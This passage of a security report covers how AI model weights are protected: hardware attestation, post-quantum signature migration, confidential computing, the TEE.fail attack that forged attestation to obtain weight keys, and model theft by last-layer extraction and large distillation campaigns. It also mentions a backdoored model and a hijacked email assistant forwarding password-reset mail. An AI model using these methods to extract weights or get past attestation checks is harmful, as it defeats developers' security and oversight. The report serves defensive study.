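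Many components, such as network cards, are too small or cheap to carry a TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) gives them an identity with much less hardware. The chip contains a unique secret, and its read-only code combines this with a measurement of the first firmware:

firmware secret = HMAC(chip secret, H(firmware))

The read-only code uses HMAC, a way of hashing data together with a secret key, to derive a new secret from the chip secret. It then blocks access to the chip secret until the next restart and passes only the new secret to the firmware, which derives its signing keys from it. Each layer can do the same for the one above.

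Changing the software on a device with a TPM leads to a different register value under the same signing key, whereas with DICE it changes the keys. This helps after a maker fixes a serious flaw. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a flaw may let a device give false information about its current state, so a vulnerable device could report that it has the fix. Under DICE, the old firmware can't sign as the new version because it never has access to the chip secret, which it would need to compute the new version's secret.

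Both designs require outsiders to trust the maker's account of what is inside the chip. OpenTitan, which Google and the British non-profit lowRISC started in 2019, publishes the design of a complete security chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly developed Caliptra, a published design for a security block that manufacturers build into larger processors and accelerators. Caliptra uses DICE for its identity. Publishing a design lets more people look for careless or malicious work in it, but can't show that the factory built the chip as published.

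### Extending trust to the accelerator

Even if the processor booted correctly, the accelerator must also be checked, because it holds the weights most of the time and has its own firmware. A standard called the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets one component verify another. The processor requests the accelerator's certificate, sends a nonce and receives signed measurements, and the two then establish keys for an encrypted connection. According to the Trusted Computing Group, newer accelerators can extend this connection into a protected virtual machine on the processor, so the server's main operating system can't read the traffic. The key server must then check the reports from both the processor and the accelerator, and confirm that the accelerator it approved is the one at the other end of the connection.

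Rajwade, an engineer at Google Cloud, describes how this works on NVIDIA's H100 chip, announced in 2022. NVIDIA gives each chip a unique identity during manufacture. The chip signs its own report and encrypts the data it exchanges with the processor. NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips have these functions too. A customer can have NVIDIA's online service check the report, which Rajwade calls a third-party audit. The service is independent of the cloud company, but it is not an independent check on NVIDIA, which also made the chip.

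Google's TPU v5p, a 2023 accelerator, gets its root of trust from Titan, a separate Google security chip. Titan identifies the server and measures its firmware, so its evidence covers the server as a whole, whereas the H100 produces evidence about itself.

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the two companies' best-known attestation products. Both protect work on a server's main processor, and a valid attestation report from either doesn't by itself cover an AMD Instinct or Amazon Trainium accelerator in the same server. Someone buying accelerators for sensitive weights should ask for a sample report and see which components it names.

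### What a passing report proves

A valid attestation report shows that someone signed the measurements with a key that the chip's manufacturer certified, and did so after the key server chose its nonce. If the chip is sound and only it has that key, the machine loaded the code that matches those measurements, as well as the matching weights if the measurement chain includes them.

An attestation report describes software as it was loaded, but the machine may run for months afterwards. If an attacker sends the model-serving program an input that exploits a bug and takes it over in memory, the register that holds the measurements doesn't change. A verifier that sends a fresh nonce will then receive a newly signed report with the same value as before the attack, so the machine will still appear uncompromised.

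A measurement also can't show whether the code was any good, since a program with a serious flaw still has a stable hash. The Trusted Computing Group says a software hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit. It suggests that makers either pay for one trusted audit that all their customers can use, or publish the programs they deploy and record them in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. The log doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code, but an operator who installed a malicious version would have to leave a copy where people could find it. That copy matters most if a government forces a cloud company to install altered software, because the company would then list the altered version as approved.

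The same limit applies to the model. Weights with a planted backdoor pass attestation if they match the list. The email assistant also passes while it forwards password-reset messages to a stranger, because the attacker hasn't changed any files. RAND's guide uses "attestation" more broadly, to include assurances about a model's performance, fairness and robustness. Those assurances come from testing the model, not from a boot record. Some researchers are trying to attest how a developer trained a model, which relates to the problem of poisoned data.

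Even so, the narrow guarantee is useful because it lets the developer check remotely that the data centre installed the developer's software, instead of relying on the data centre's report. It also prevents a thief who has only the disks from using the weights.

### Makers, factories and keys

A counterfeit chip fails attestation because it has no certified key, but a genuine chip with a malicious change in its design would have one and pass. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a catalogue of ways an adversary could compromise custom chips during development and manufacture. Its 18 categories cover design requirements, design software and components bought from other companies (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*). Guo and Tomlinson think the rush for AI hardware has increased these risks and left the supply chain concentrated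 and poorly secured.

Having different companies make the chip and run the data centre helps, because an attacker may then have to corrupt both. The Trusted Computing Group notes that this separation is weakening as cloud companies make more of their own chips. When a TPU runs in Google's cloud, Google designs the accelerator, runs the data centre and writes much of the software that the attestation report describes. A developer worried about outside hackers can accept this arrangement, but Google's signature gives little assurance against Google itself.

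Hardware protections can also fail when attackers obtain secret keys. Binarly, another firmware security company, reported in 2024 that hundreds of computer models used a secure-boot key that AMI had meant only for testing and had labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The private key had leaked online, so anyone who found it could bypass secure boot on those machines. An attacker might also copy a device's secret at the factory, if the factory creates it outside the chip, or extract it from the finished chip by physical attack. Either way, the attacker could then forge attestation reports.

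The developer's key server also becomes a target. Anyone who can add an entry to the approved list can get the key to the weights for a machine running any software they choose, so changes to the list should require the same two-person approval as moving the weights.

### Signatures and the warnings of December 2026

Hardware roots of trust and attestation depend on public-key signatures, even when makers are honest and guard their keys carefully. The maker signs firmware and certificates, and the chip signs reports. Someone who could derive a private key from the public one could sign malicious firmware in the maker's name or produce reports from chips that don't exist. The hash chain has no private key to derive, but the register is of little use to a remote verifier if anyone can forge the signature on its value.

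Engineers have long expected quantum computers to eventually break the usual signature methods. On December 2, 2026, the NSA told owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It called new discoveries by AI companies and advances in quantum computing a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to existing systems.

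In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not published their methods or named the affected systems, but they say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

Outsiders have had to guess which systems are weaker, and most of the clues point to P-256, a widely used elliptic curve (the mathematical object behind a common type of signature). Google said that from March 15, 2027, Chrome would stop trusting website certificates that depend on a certificate authority's P-256 key. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* lists P-256, the related Curve25519 and 2048-bit RSA among the weaker algorithms that Mozilla wants to stop using. Mozilla doesn't believe that the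 larger P-384 and RSA-4096 are at immediate risk. It has no inside information either, and is assuming that a well-resourced state might now be able to break at least one common system. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography consultant quoted in *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), saw no sign that the browser makers believe anyone can break P-256 in practice today.

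If the guess is right, some attestation systems are more exposed than others. Many TPMs hold RSA-2048 or P-256 keys, and Intel has used P-256 to sign reports from its confidential-computing processors. AMD's equivalent processors and NVIDIA's H100 use P-384. The best published attack takes about 2^128 steps against P-256 and 2^192 against P-384, so a method that only reduces the computation needed could make it practical to break P-256 but not P-384. The attackers most likely to have such a method are the state agencies that SL5 is meant to stop.

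Moving to larger keys is a reasonable stopgap. According to TecnoAndroid's *NSA, sei passi per accelerare la crittografia post quantistica*, the NSA accepts 3072-bit RSA or P-384 as an interim measure for organisations that run their own certificate systems. In November, though, the NSA and its partners had cautioned that larger keys bring only marginal, short-lived gains, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA, ASD Issue Vendor PQC Readiness Questions*. That caution was about quantum computers, which need only somewhat more work to break a somewhat longer key.

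The longer-term replacements differ for firmware and reports. For firmware, the NSA's list of approved algorithms includes LMS and XMSS, two signature methods built from hash functions (Stern, 2026). The signer must never reuse a one-time key, and each public key allows only a limited number of signatures. These limits are practical for a manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year in a guarded room, but much less so for a chip that signs a new report for every nonce. Reports will therefore mostly need the general-purpose method, ML-DSA.

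ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these problems, also found with unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes the company as saying that the method beats older ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses, but that the result still lowers its long-term confidence in this family of lattices. More than 20 cryptographers who reviewed the work recommended continuing the move and choosing the highest security level each application can support. The NSA already requires that level, ML-DSA-87, for national security systems. The result seems a good reason to build chips that can change methods again, but not to stay with P-256. Hash-based firmware signatures don't rely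 on lattices.

Hardware causes the most difficulty when cryptographic algorithms have to change. The NSA wants organisations to re-sign their firmware with post-quantum algorithms, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. A new signature helps only if the chip can check it, and the code that checks the first signature is in read-only memory, which can't be updated. An ML-DSA-87 signature also takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for P-384, which is awkward for a small security chip. Caliptra's second version includes circuits for ML-DSA, but they can't be added to chips already in servers. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA as saying that these algorithms "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". The agency expects some owners to have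 to replace hardware.

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027. They can change their key servers and certificates by then, but they depend on manufacturers to change the start-up code in their accelerators. The key server's connections should probably come first, because an attacker who today records the encrypted weights and the exchange that delivers their key can keep both until the exchange becomes breakable. Signatures are less urgent because a forged one is useful only while some machine still accepts it.

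The most sensitive US federal systems must use post-quantum signatures by December 31, 2031, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). An accelerator bought now and used for five years would be retired just before that deadline. NIST's current timetable permits the older methods until 2035. On December 3 it said it would retire them sooner, but Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that it gave no new dates, so companies ordering chips this winter will have to choose without knowing them.

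## Confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware

Once the key server releases the key, the machine decrypts the weights, and the encryption on disk no longer protects them. Encryption works well for stored files and network messages because nobody needs to compute with them while they are stored or in transit. But to produce an answer, an accelerator multiplies and adds the weights and the numbers that represent the prompt, which requires their unencrypted values. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but it is not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI services, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

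On an ordinary server, the operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. The hypervisor, which lets several virtual machines share a server, can read the memory of all of them. A cloud administrator, or a hacker who has taken over either layer, can therefore copy decrypted weights and users' prompts from memory.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to close this gap. It is a hardware-isolated area whose memory neither the operating system nor the machine's operator should be able to read or change. Confidential computing means running work inside TEEs, so that data and model weights stay protected while in use. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a cloud company can run the chip, while a processor maker secures it and the customer controls the data. An AI service adds a fourth party, the model owner, who may not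 trust any of the others.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the company that uses the email assistant owns the emails, the AI developer owns the weights, and a cloud company owns the servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which each of the three can keep its secrets from the others.

The weights go in first. They sit encrypted in the cloud company's storage until a program inside a TEE on the server's main processor passes attestation and receives the key. The program decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them across. Each request then takes a similar route:

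| Step | Where the text is readable | What the cloud company can observe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The employee's software checks the TEE's attestation report and encrypts the prompt with the public key in it | On the employee's computer | Nothing yet |
| 2. Ordinary programs on the server pass the prompt to the TEE | Nowhere in the data centre | Encrypted data, its size and its time of arrival |
| 3. The program in the processor's TEE decrypts the prompt and prepares it for the model | Inside that TEE | That the program is busy |
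| 4. The program encrypts the prompt again and sends it to the accelerator | Nowhere along the way | Encrypted data and its size |
| 5. The accelerator decrypts the prompt and runs the model | In the accelerator's private memory, beside the weights | That the accelerator is busy |
| 6. The answer returns by the same route, encrypted on each stretch | In both TEEs, then on the employee's computer | Encrypted data, its size and its timing |

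In a simpler version, the cloud company decrypts the prompt when it arrives and passes it to the TEE as plain text. This still protects the weights, but the cloud company can read the emails in it. A customer who buys a "confidential" AI service should therefore ask whether it protects the customer's data or only the model weights.

The TEE also protects data only while it is inside. When the assistant searches the company's files or sends a reply, text leaves the TEE, and its secrecy then depends on the connection and the system that receives it.

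### The program inside, and its key

Only the program running in a TEE can access the data inside, and that program can decrypt both the emails and the weights. The customer has to worry that a program written by the AI developer will copy emails out, and the developer has the same worry about the weights if the cloud company wrote the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose letting all parties read the source code.

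Reading the source isn't quite enough, because whoever compiles it could add code that isn't there. A reproducible build solves this because the same source always produces an identical program file, so each party can compile its own copy and compare it with the one in use. The program can also be fairly small and generic, since it only needs to load and run a model, and one audited version can serve many models. It should contain no secrets of its own because anyone may reverse-engineer it.

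The program can still have bugs. If a malformed prompt lets an attacker take it over, the attacker gains access to the one place where everything is readable. As with firmware, a fix helps only if somebody removes the old version from the key server's approved list. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the server that runs the program can start the old version and obtain the key.

The key server's location also affects security. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account there can grant themselves access with one edit to the rules. A server in the developer's own building avoids this, but the developer has to build and defend it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively demanding a stricter arrangement, in which the key is generated inside the TEE and never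 leaves it. This is awkward in practice because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key has to be kept in the encrypted memory of a program that is always running.

### Two ways to include the accelerator

TEEs on main processors are nearly two decades older than those on AI accelerators, if Arm's TrustZone (2004) is counted. Main-processor TEEs don't help much on their own, because the model runs on the accelerator, and anyone who can read the accelerator's memory can take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the protection to the accelerator.

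With native support, the accelerator has its own TEE. It decrypts data internally, turns off debugging tools and performance counters while it works, and signs its own attestation report. The six steps above are based on this design, with one TEE on the processor and another on the accelerator. In a stricter variant, prompts and weights reach the accelerator encrypted under keys that only the accelerator can obtain. The processor passes along data it can't read, so it needs no TEE.

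Accelerators that lack these features can instead use a bridge, in which the processor's TEE takes exclusive control of the accelerator and hardware stops other software on the server from reaching it. However, data crosses the connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the approach is not airtight. Someone with physical access could also target the accelerator's memory. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, notes that many prototypes built without support from the chip's maker hold data there as plain text. The bridge is mainly useful against attackers who have broken into the server's software.

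A prototype from Huawei shows that the stricter native variant is possible on an existing chip. In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues modified the firmware of the company's Ascend 910A accelerator so that it treats the whole server as hostile. Encryption alone isn't enough, because the server sends the accelerator a list of tasks, such as "multiply these two tables of numbers", and a hostile server could add one that copies the weights back out. The modified chip therefore checks the list before decrypting anything, and blocks the server's access to the memory involved until the chip has encrypted the results. The prototype serves one customer at a time and doesn't address side channels, which are indirect leaks through, for example, timing or power use.

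### What is available, and what it costs

NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics chip to offer confidential computing. The feature shipped in July 2023 and became generally available in 2024. Its successor, Blackwell, also encrypts traffic between chips that share a large model. Google announced cloud servers with confidential H100s in May 2025, according to a timeline on the personal site Unmitigated Risk. The work is less advanced for the leading models. Gekker and colleagues reported in July 2026 that two projects to bring confidential computing to commercial services were under way, one by Microsoft and OpenAI and the other by Amazon and Anthropic.

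In early 2026 the blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, reviewed chipmakers' public documentation and found native support for confidential computing only at NVIDIA. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips lacked it, and AMD's Instinct accelerators could use only the bridged design. A Google representative said at an October 2025 workshop that more demand might put the feature on the TPU roadmap. Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium and NVIDIA chips, so at the time it could not have given its models the same protection everywhere. It could keep its most sensitive weights on NVIDIA hardware, but that gets harder to enforce as a company uses more kinds of chip.

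For a while, the expected loss of speed was a reason not to adopt confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran language models on the same server with confidential mode on and off, using B200 accelerators and Intel's TDX, a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1 to 3 percent with careful configuration, and by 30 to 40 percent with the usual software at its default settings. To match 1,000 unprotected accelerators, a company would need about 1,030 at a 3 percent loss and about 1,540 at a 35 percent loss, so careful configuration would save about 500 accelerators. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in the lower figure, though they also report the higher one.

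Much of the overhead is a fixed delay each time the processor and the accelerator communicate. Suppose this delay adds 1 millisecond to each step of the model's work. If a step takes 5 milliseconds, throughput falls by about 17 percent, but if the accelerator handles many requests together and a step takes 50 milliseconds, throughput falls by only 2 percent. Measurements fit this pattern. On an H200 running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, *EnclaveX* (2026) reports high overhead for short inputs and small batches, which shrinks as both grow. Dhar and colleagues measured a performance loss of 0.91 percent on a model with 125 million weights and 0.028 percent on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion.

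*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) compared two models and found that confidential mode reduced throughput by a fairly steady amount, but that the larger model could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in that mode. An operator who plans only for the average loss could therefore run out of capacity at peak hours.

### What is still missing

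Most of this work concerns inference, or running a finished model. Training involves equally valuable secrets, including private data, unpublished methods and the versions of the model saved along the way. According to elsiejang1, the H100 generation can't run large training jobs in confidential mode, and Blackwell only begins to fix this. If the developer trains a model on unprotected machines, a readable copy of the weights exists before any TEE is involved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying that copy as soon as the encrypted one is ready, or training inside a TEE from the start.

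Debugging is harder, because engineers inspect a failing program with the same tools a thief would use. Gekker and colleagues list monitoring, and responding to an incident without being able to inspect the TEE, among the obstacles to companies adopting confidential computing. If nobody can read customers' prompts, the developer also can't easily notice a customer who is harvesting answers to train a rival model. The developer could run misuse-detection software inside the TEE, but the customer would then have to accept that program too and decide what it may report.

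Attestation reports also have no common format. A developer who rents servers with AMD processors and NVIDIA accelerators has to write separate code to check each company's reports, and a mistake in that code can cause it to accept a fake report. NIST's guidance on TEEs was no help when elsiejang1 reviewed it, because NIST had last updated it in February 2023, five months before the first confidential accelerator shipped.

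The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance for AI security, with unusually little disagreement. But it came last for cost-effectiveness among the 20 leading priorities. That score is importance divided by the effort required and by the number of existing projects, so confidential computing scored low partly because many people are already working on it and partly because the experts expect the remaining work to take a lot of effort.

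### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail*, published by Chuang, Seto and colleagues in October 2025, describes an attack on the TEEs in current server processors. The researchers placed a device between a server's memory and its processor and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000, much of it second-hand. OC1, RAND's weakest class of attacker, could afford this equipment but would lack the skill to carry out the attack.

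The attack works because these processors use deterministic encryption for their memory. The encrypted form of a value depends only on the value, the key and the memory address, so if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted number is the same both times. In this toy version, the processor adds a secret number to each value and keeps the last two digits. The secret number is 45 for address A and 71 for address B. In the last column, the processor also adds a number that changes with every write (17, 34, 51 and so on).

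| Write | Address | Real value | Deterministic encryption | With a changing number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 12 | 57 | 74 |
| 2 | A | 30 | 75 | 09 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 57 | 08 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 57 | 25 |
| 5 | B | 12 | 83 | 68 |

Someone who sees only the fourth column doesn't know the secret numbers, but can tell that writes 1, 3 and 4 put the same value in address A. If they work out what write 1 contained, they also know the other two. The last column shows no such pattern. When a secret determines which values a program uses and in what order, as in some code for digital signatures, an observer can use the repeats to reconstruct the secret without breaking the encryption.

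Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers did use a changing number. Tracking one for every piece of memory takes space and time, and those TEEs could protect only 512 megabytes. Server makers wanted up to a terabyte, which is about what a large model needs, so they dropped the changing number. The encryption is built into the processor's circuits, and Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption on existing chips with an update.

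Chuang and colleagues attacked an Intel server that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, and recovered a key that certifies attestation reports. With that key they could sign reports for TEEs that did not exist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. They did not extract AMD's attestation key, so this result is narrower, but any secret that leaks in a similar way could be at risk.

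Chuang and colleagues did not need to attack NVIDIA's accelerators, which use different memory. A customer who checks a confidential accelerator also relies on the processor's report to show that the accelerator is attached to the protected machine. Once the team could forge that report, they could present a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the work without any protection. A developer's key server that accepted this evidence would have released the key to the weights.

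TEE.fail grew out of WireTap, an earlier attack by the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers on an older type of memory. A different group attacked that older memory with Battering RAM, also published in 2025. Its device goes beyond observing memory by making two addresses lead to the same memory location.

### When "out of scope" is an adequate answer

Intel and AMD did not dispute the findings. AMD said in its notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it planned no fix because its TEE was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel said the research didn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Both companies had stated these limits before the attack, and they designed these products for data centres where the operator guards the machines.

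The answer is adequate for a developer who trusts the cloud company but worries about hackers, careless administrators or other customers on the same server, since none of them can put a device inside the machine. It is much weaker when the operator may be the attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list running a model on a customer's own premises among the uses of confidential computing, and there the customer has physical access to the server and unlimited time to tamper with it. The same problem arises in a data centre in a country whose government could compel the staff to help. elsiejang1 raises this because American policy now encourages companies to export complete AI systems. RAND requires TEEs at SL4 to withstand physical attack, and the makers of these products say they do not.

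Guards at the data centre don't solve the whole problem, even for a developer who trusts the cloud company. The attacker needs physical access to a machine of the right type, but it doesn't have to be the one the developer rents. They can buy a server, extract its key at home and send forged reports from there. The key server receives valid evidence from a genuine Intel chip and cannot detect that the chip is outside the data centre.

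One remedy is to check which machine signed the report and who owns it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a scheme in which an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor in its buildings. The key server then compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. A stolen key doesn't help an attacker with a machine elsewhere, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the identifier of the chip it came from. The check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. AMD and Intel have comparable schemes, but AMD's is mainly for cloud companies, and each works only with its maker's processors. Chuang and colleagues report that, after they disclosed the attack, several services were adding checks of this kind.

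This is a good repair, but it restores some of the trust that TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary. The developer must again trust the cloud company to guard its buildings and keep an honest list of machines, but no longer has to trust every administrator. A bribed technician inside the building can still carry out the attack, and Sakurai leaves the organisation to deal with that case.

Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD can't dismiss that attack as out of scope for being physical, and restricting physical access to the machines would not have prevented it.

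The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines the goal as making it economically or logically not worthwhile for a machine's owner to get at the data inside. Whether a TEE meets that goal depends partly on what it holds. An attack that takes $1,000 of equipment and some months of skilled work may not be worthwhile for one company's email, but it would be well worthwhile for weights that cost $100 million to train.

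### A module built only for weights

Current TEEs are added to general-purpose chips and depend on dozens of hardware and software components, any of which might expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues propose designing a new device from scratch, a secure weight module that stores a model's weights and does all the computing with them inside a tamper-resistant case. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy memory.

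The device would have a small, fixed interface. An authorised party could load weights, users could send a prompt and receive an answer, and the device could prove its identity. No command would allow anyone to read the weights back. The chip would store the weights in write-once memory, separate from the memory for prompts and answers, with fixed wiring between the two. A separate monitor would check that the chip performs only permitted operations.

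Banks and certificate authorities already use something similar for cryptographic keys. A hardware security module holds a key and signs messages with it but never releases it. Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues built a framework called Parfait for proving that a module's software and circuits leak nothing beyond what its specification allows, including through timing. This kind of proof, called formal verification, shows mathematically that a design behaves as specified for every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Modern processors, with billions of transistors and complicated internals, are probably too complex to verify this way. A chip that runs one kind of model with a short list of instructions might be simple enough, which is a large part of the module's appeal.

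A proof about a circuit diagram doesn't cover what happens when somebody drills into the chip or measures its power use, so the case still has to resist tampering. The specification is also difficult to write. Cryptographers have spent decades working out what a signing device's signatures reveal about its key, but nobody has done the equivalent for AI models, whose answers always reveal something about the weights. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting how much detail the module returns, or adding noise.

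Tamper-resistant enclosures are hard to build for AI chips. They typically detect an intrusion and erase the data inside, which suits small devices that store cryptographic keys and give off little heat. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that AI chips run hot and exchange enormous amounts of data with neighbouring chips, so coolant and fast connections have to pass through the enclosure. It also notes limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise finds that nobody has tested these techniques extensively on high-performance AI chips.

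The size of leading models makes this worse. A terabyte of weights would need 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Newer chips hold more, but a module for a leading model would still have to enclose several accelerators in one case or protect every link between separate cases. In a false alarm, the developer would lose only a copy of the weights, but the whole group of accelerators would stop until somebody had inspected it and reloaded the weights.

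The proposal assumes a chip specialised for transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a chip with fixed functions might not run whatever replaces transformers. Gekker and colleagues also want the module to lose less than about 10 percent of performance, and they expect the accelerator's design to be a bigger obstacle to this than the security features.

They cite estimates from a 2023 book chapter that tamper resistance capable of stopping a leading state would take 18 months to four years to develop. They think the complete module, of which tamper resistance is only one part, is probably several years from production. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029, so the first companies to try will probably have to rely on commercial accelerators, a guarded building and an inventory of the chips inside.

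## Copying a model through its answers

Even if the email assistant's developer had flawless hardware and guards, so that nobody could read the weights, customers would still receive answers computed from those weights. Someone who collects enough answers can therefore learn about the model without breaking into anything. Security researchers use the term "model extraction" for recovering a model's parameters or abilities from its answers.

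An attacker can recover a model's parameters by treating its answers as equations and solving for the weights. The best-known case produced nearly exact values, but for only one layer of a model. An attacker who only wants the model's abilities can instead train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. This produces a rougher copy of the whole model, and the copy's weights may look nothing like the original's. Distillation requires only ordinary accounts, though usually thousands of them.

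### Recovering the last layer

To choose the next token, a language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Its last layer multiplies the hidden vector by a table of weights, W, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden vector

The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the list has 32,000, one for each token in the vocabulary. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this difference to measure the vector's length from outside the model and then to recover W.

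In this toy model, the vocabulary has five tokens and the hidden vector has two numbers. The hidden vectors for the three prompts are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (4, −3). The attacker sees only the last three columns.

| Token | Weights in W (secret) | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2, −1 | 3 | −1 | 11 |
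| E | 1, 3 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

The attacker checks whether the third column is a mixture of the other two, *a* times prompt 1 plus *b* times prompt 2. Tokens A and B give 2a + b = 4 and a + 3b = −3, so a is 3 and b is −2. The same mixture gives 1, 11 and −5 for the remaining tokens, and all three match the third column. This would almost never happen if the hidden vector had three numbers. Further prompts also fit this pattern, so the attacker concludes that the hidden size is two.

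The attacker also has most of what they need to know about W. The columns for prompts 1 and 2 are W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two table made up of the first two hidden vectors. A model with last-layer rows (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4), (3, −1) and (5, 10) and hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) would give the same scores. The attacker can't find out which version is real by sending more prompts, so they recover W only up to multiplication by an unknown two-by-two table.

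Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column fits perfectly. Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard method, to measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sharp drop. They estimated a hidden size of 2,047 for Pythia 1.4B, an open model whose actual hidden size is 2,048. For GPT-2 Small, their estimate was 757. Its official hidden size is 768, but they found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

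No commercial service they knew of returned the full list of scores. Some did return log-probabilities (a form of the scores) for the top five tokens, and let customers raise the score of any token they chose. By raising four tokens at a time and comparing them with a fixed fifth, the team could work through the whole vocabulary. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the last layer |
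|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. The team extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, and then deleted the data.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. A service can stop customers from adjusting token scores and seeing log-probabilities in the same request, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. Hiding the log-probabilities completely isn't enough, because Carlini and colleagues could still work out the scores by seeing which token ranked highest, using about 3.7 requests per score. Letting customers ban tokens but not adjust their scores would stop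 the attack, but some developers use the adjustments to control a model's output.

In LLaMA 7B, the last layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2 percent of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to copy the earlier layers, because the steps between layers are not linear, and they expected no immediate practical harm if someone copied the last one. But two minor features meant to help programmers had let customers compute exact facts about a secret model for a few dollars.

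### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation is simpler. The distiller sends prompts to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The reasoning the teacher writes before an answer is especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. A distiller can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts.

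In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude without permission, with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September the company had linked further campaigns to seven, and published much larger numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
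|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
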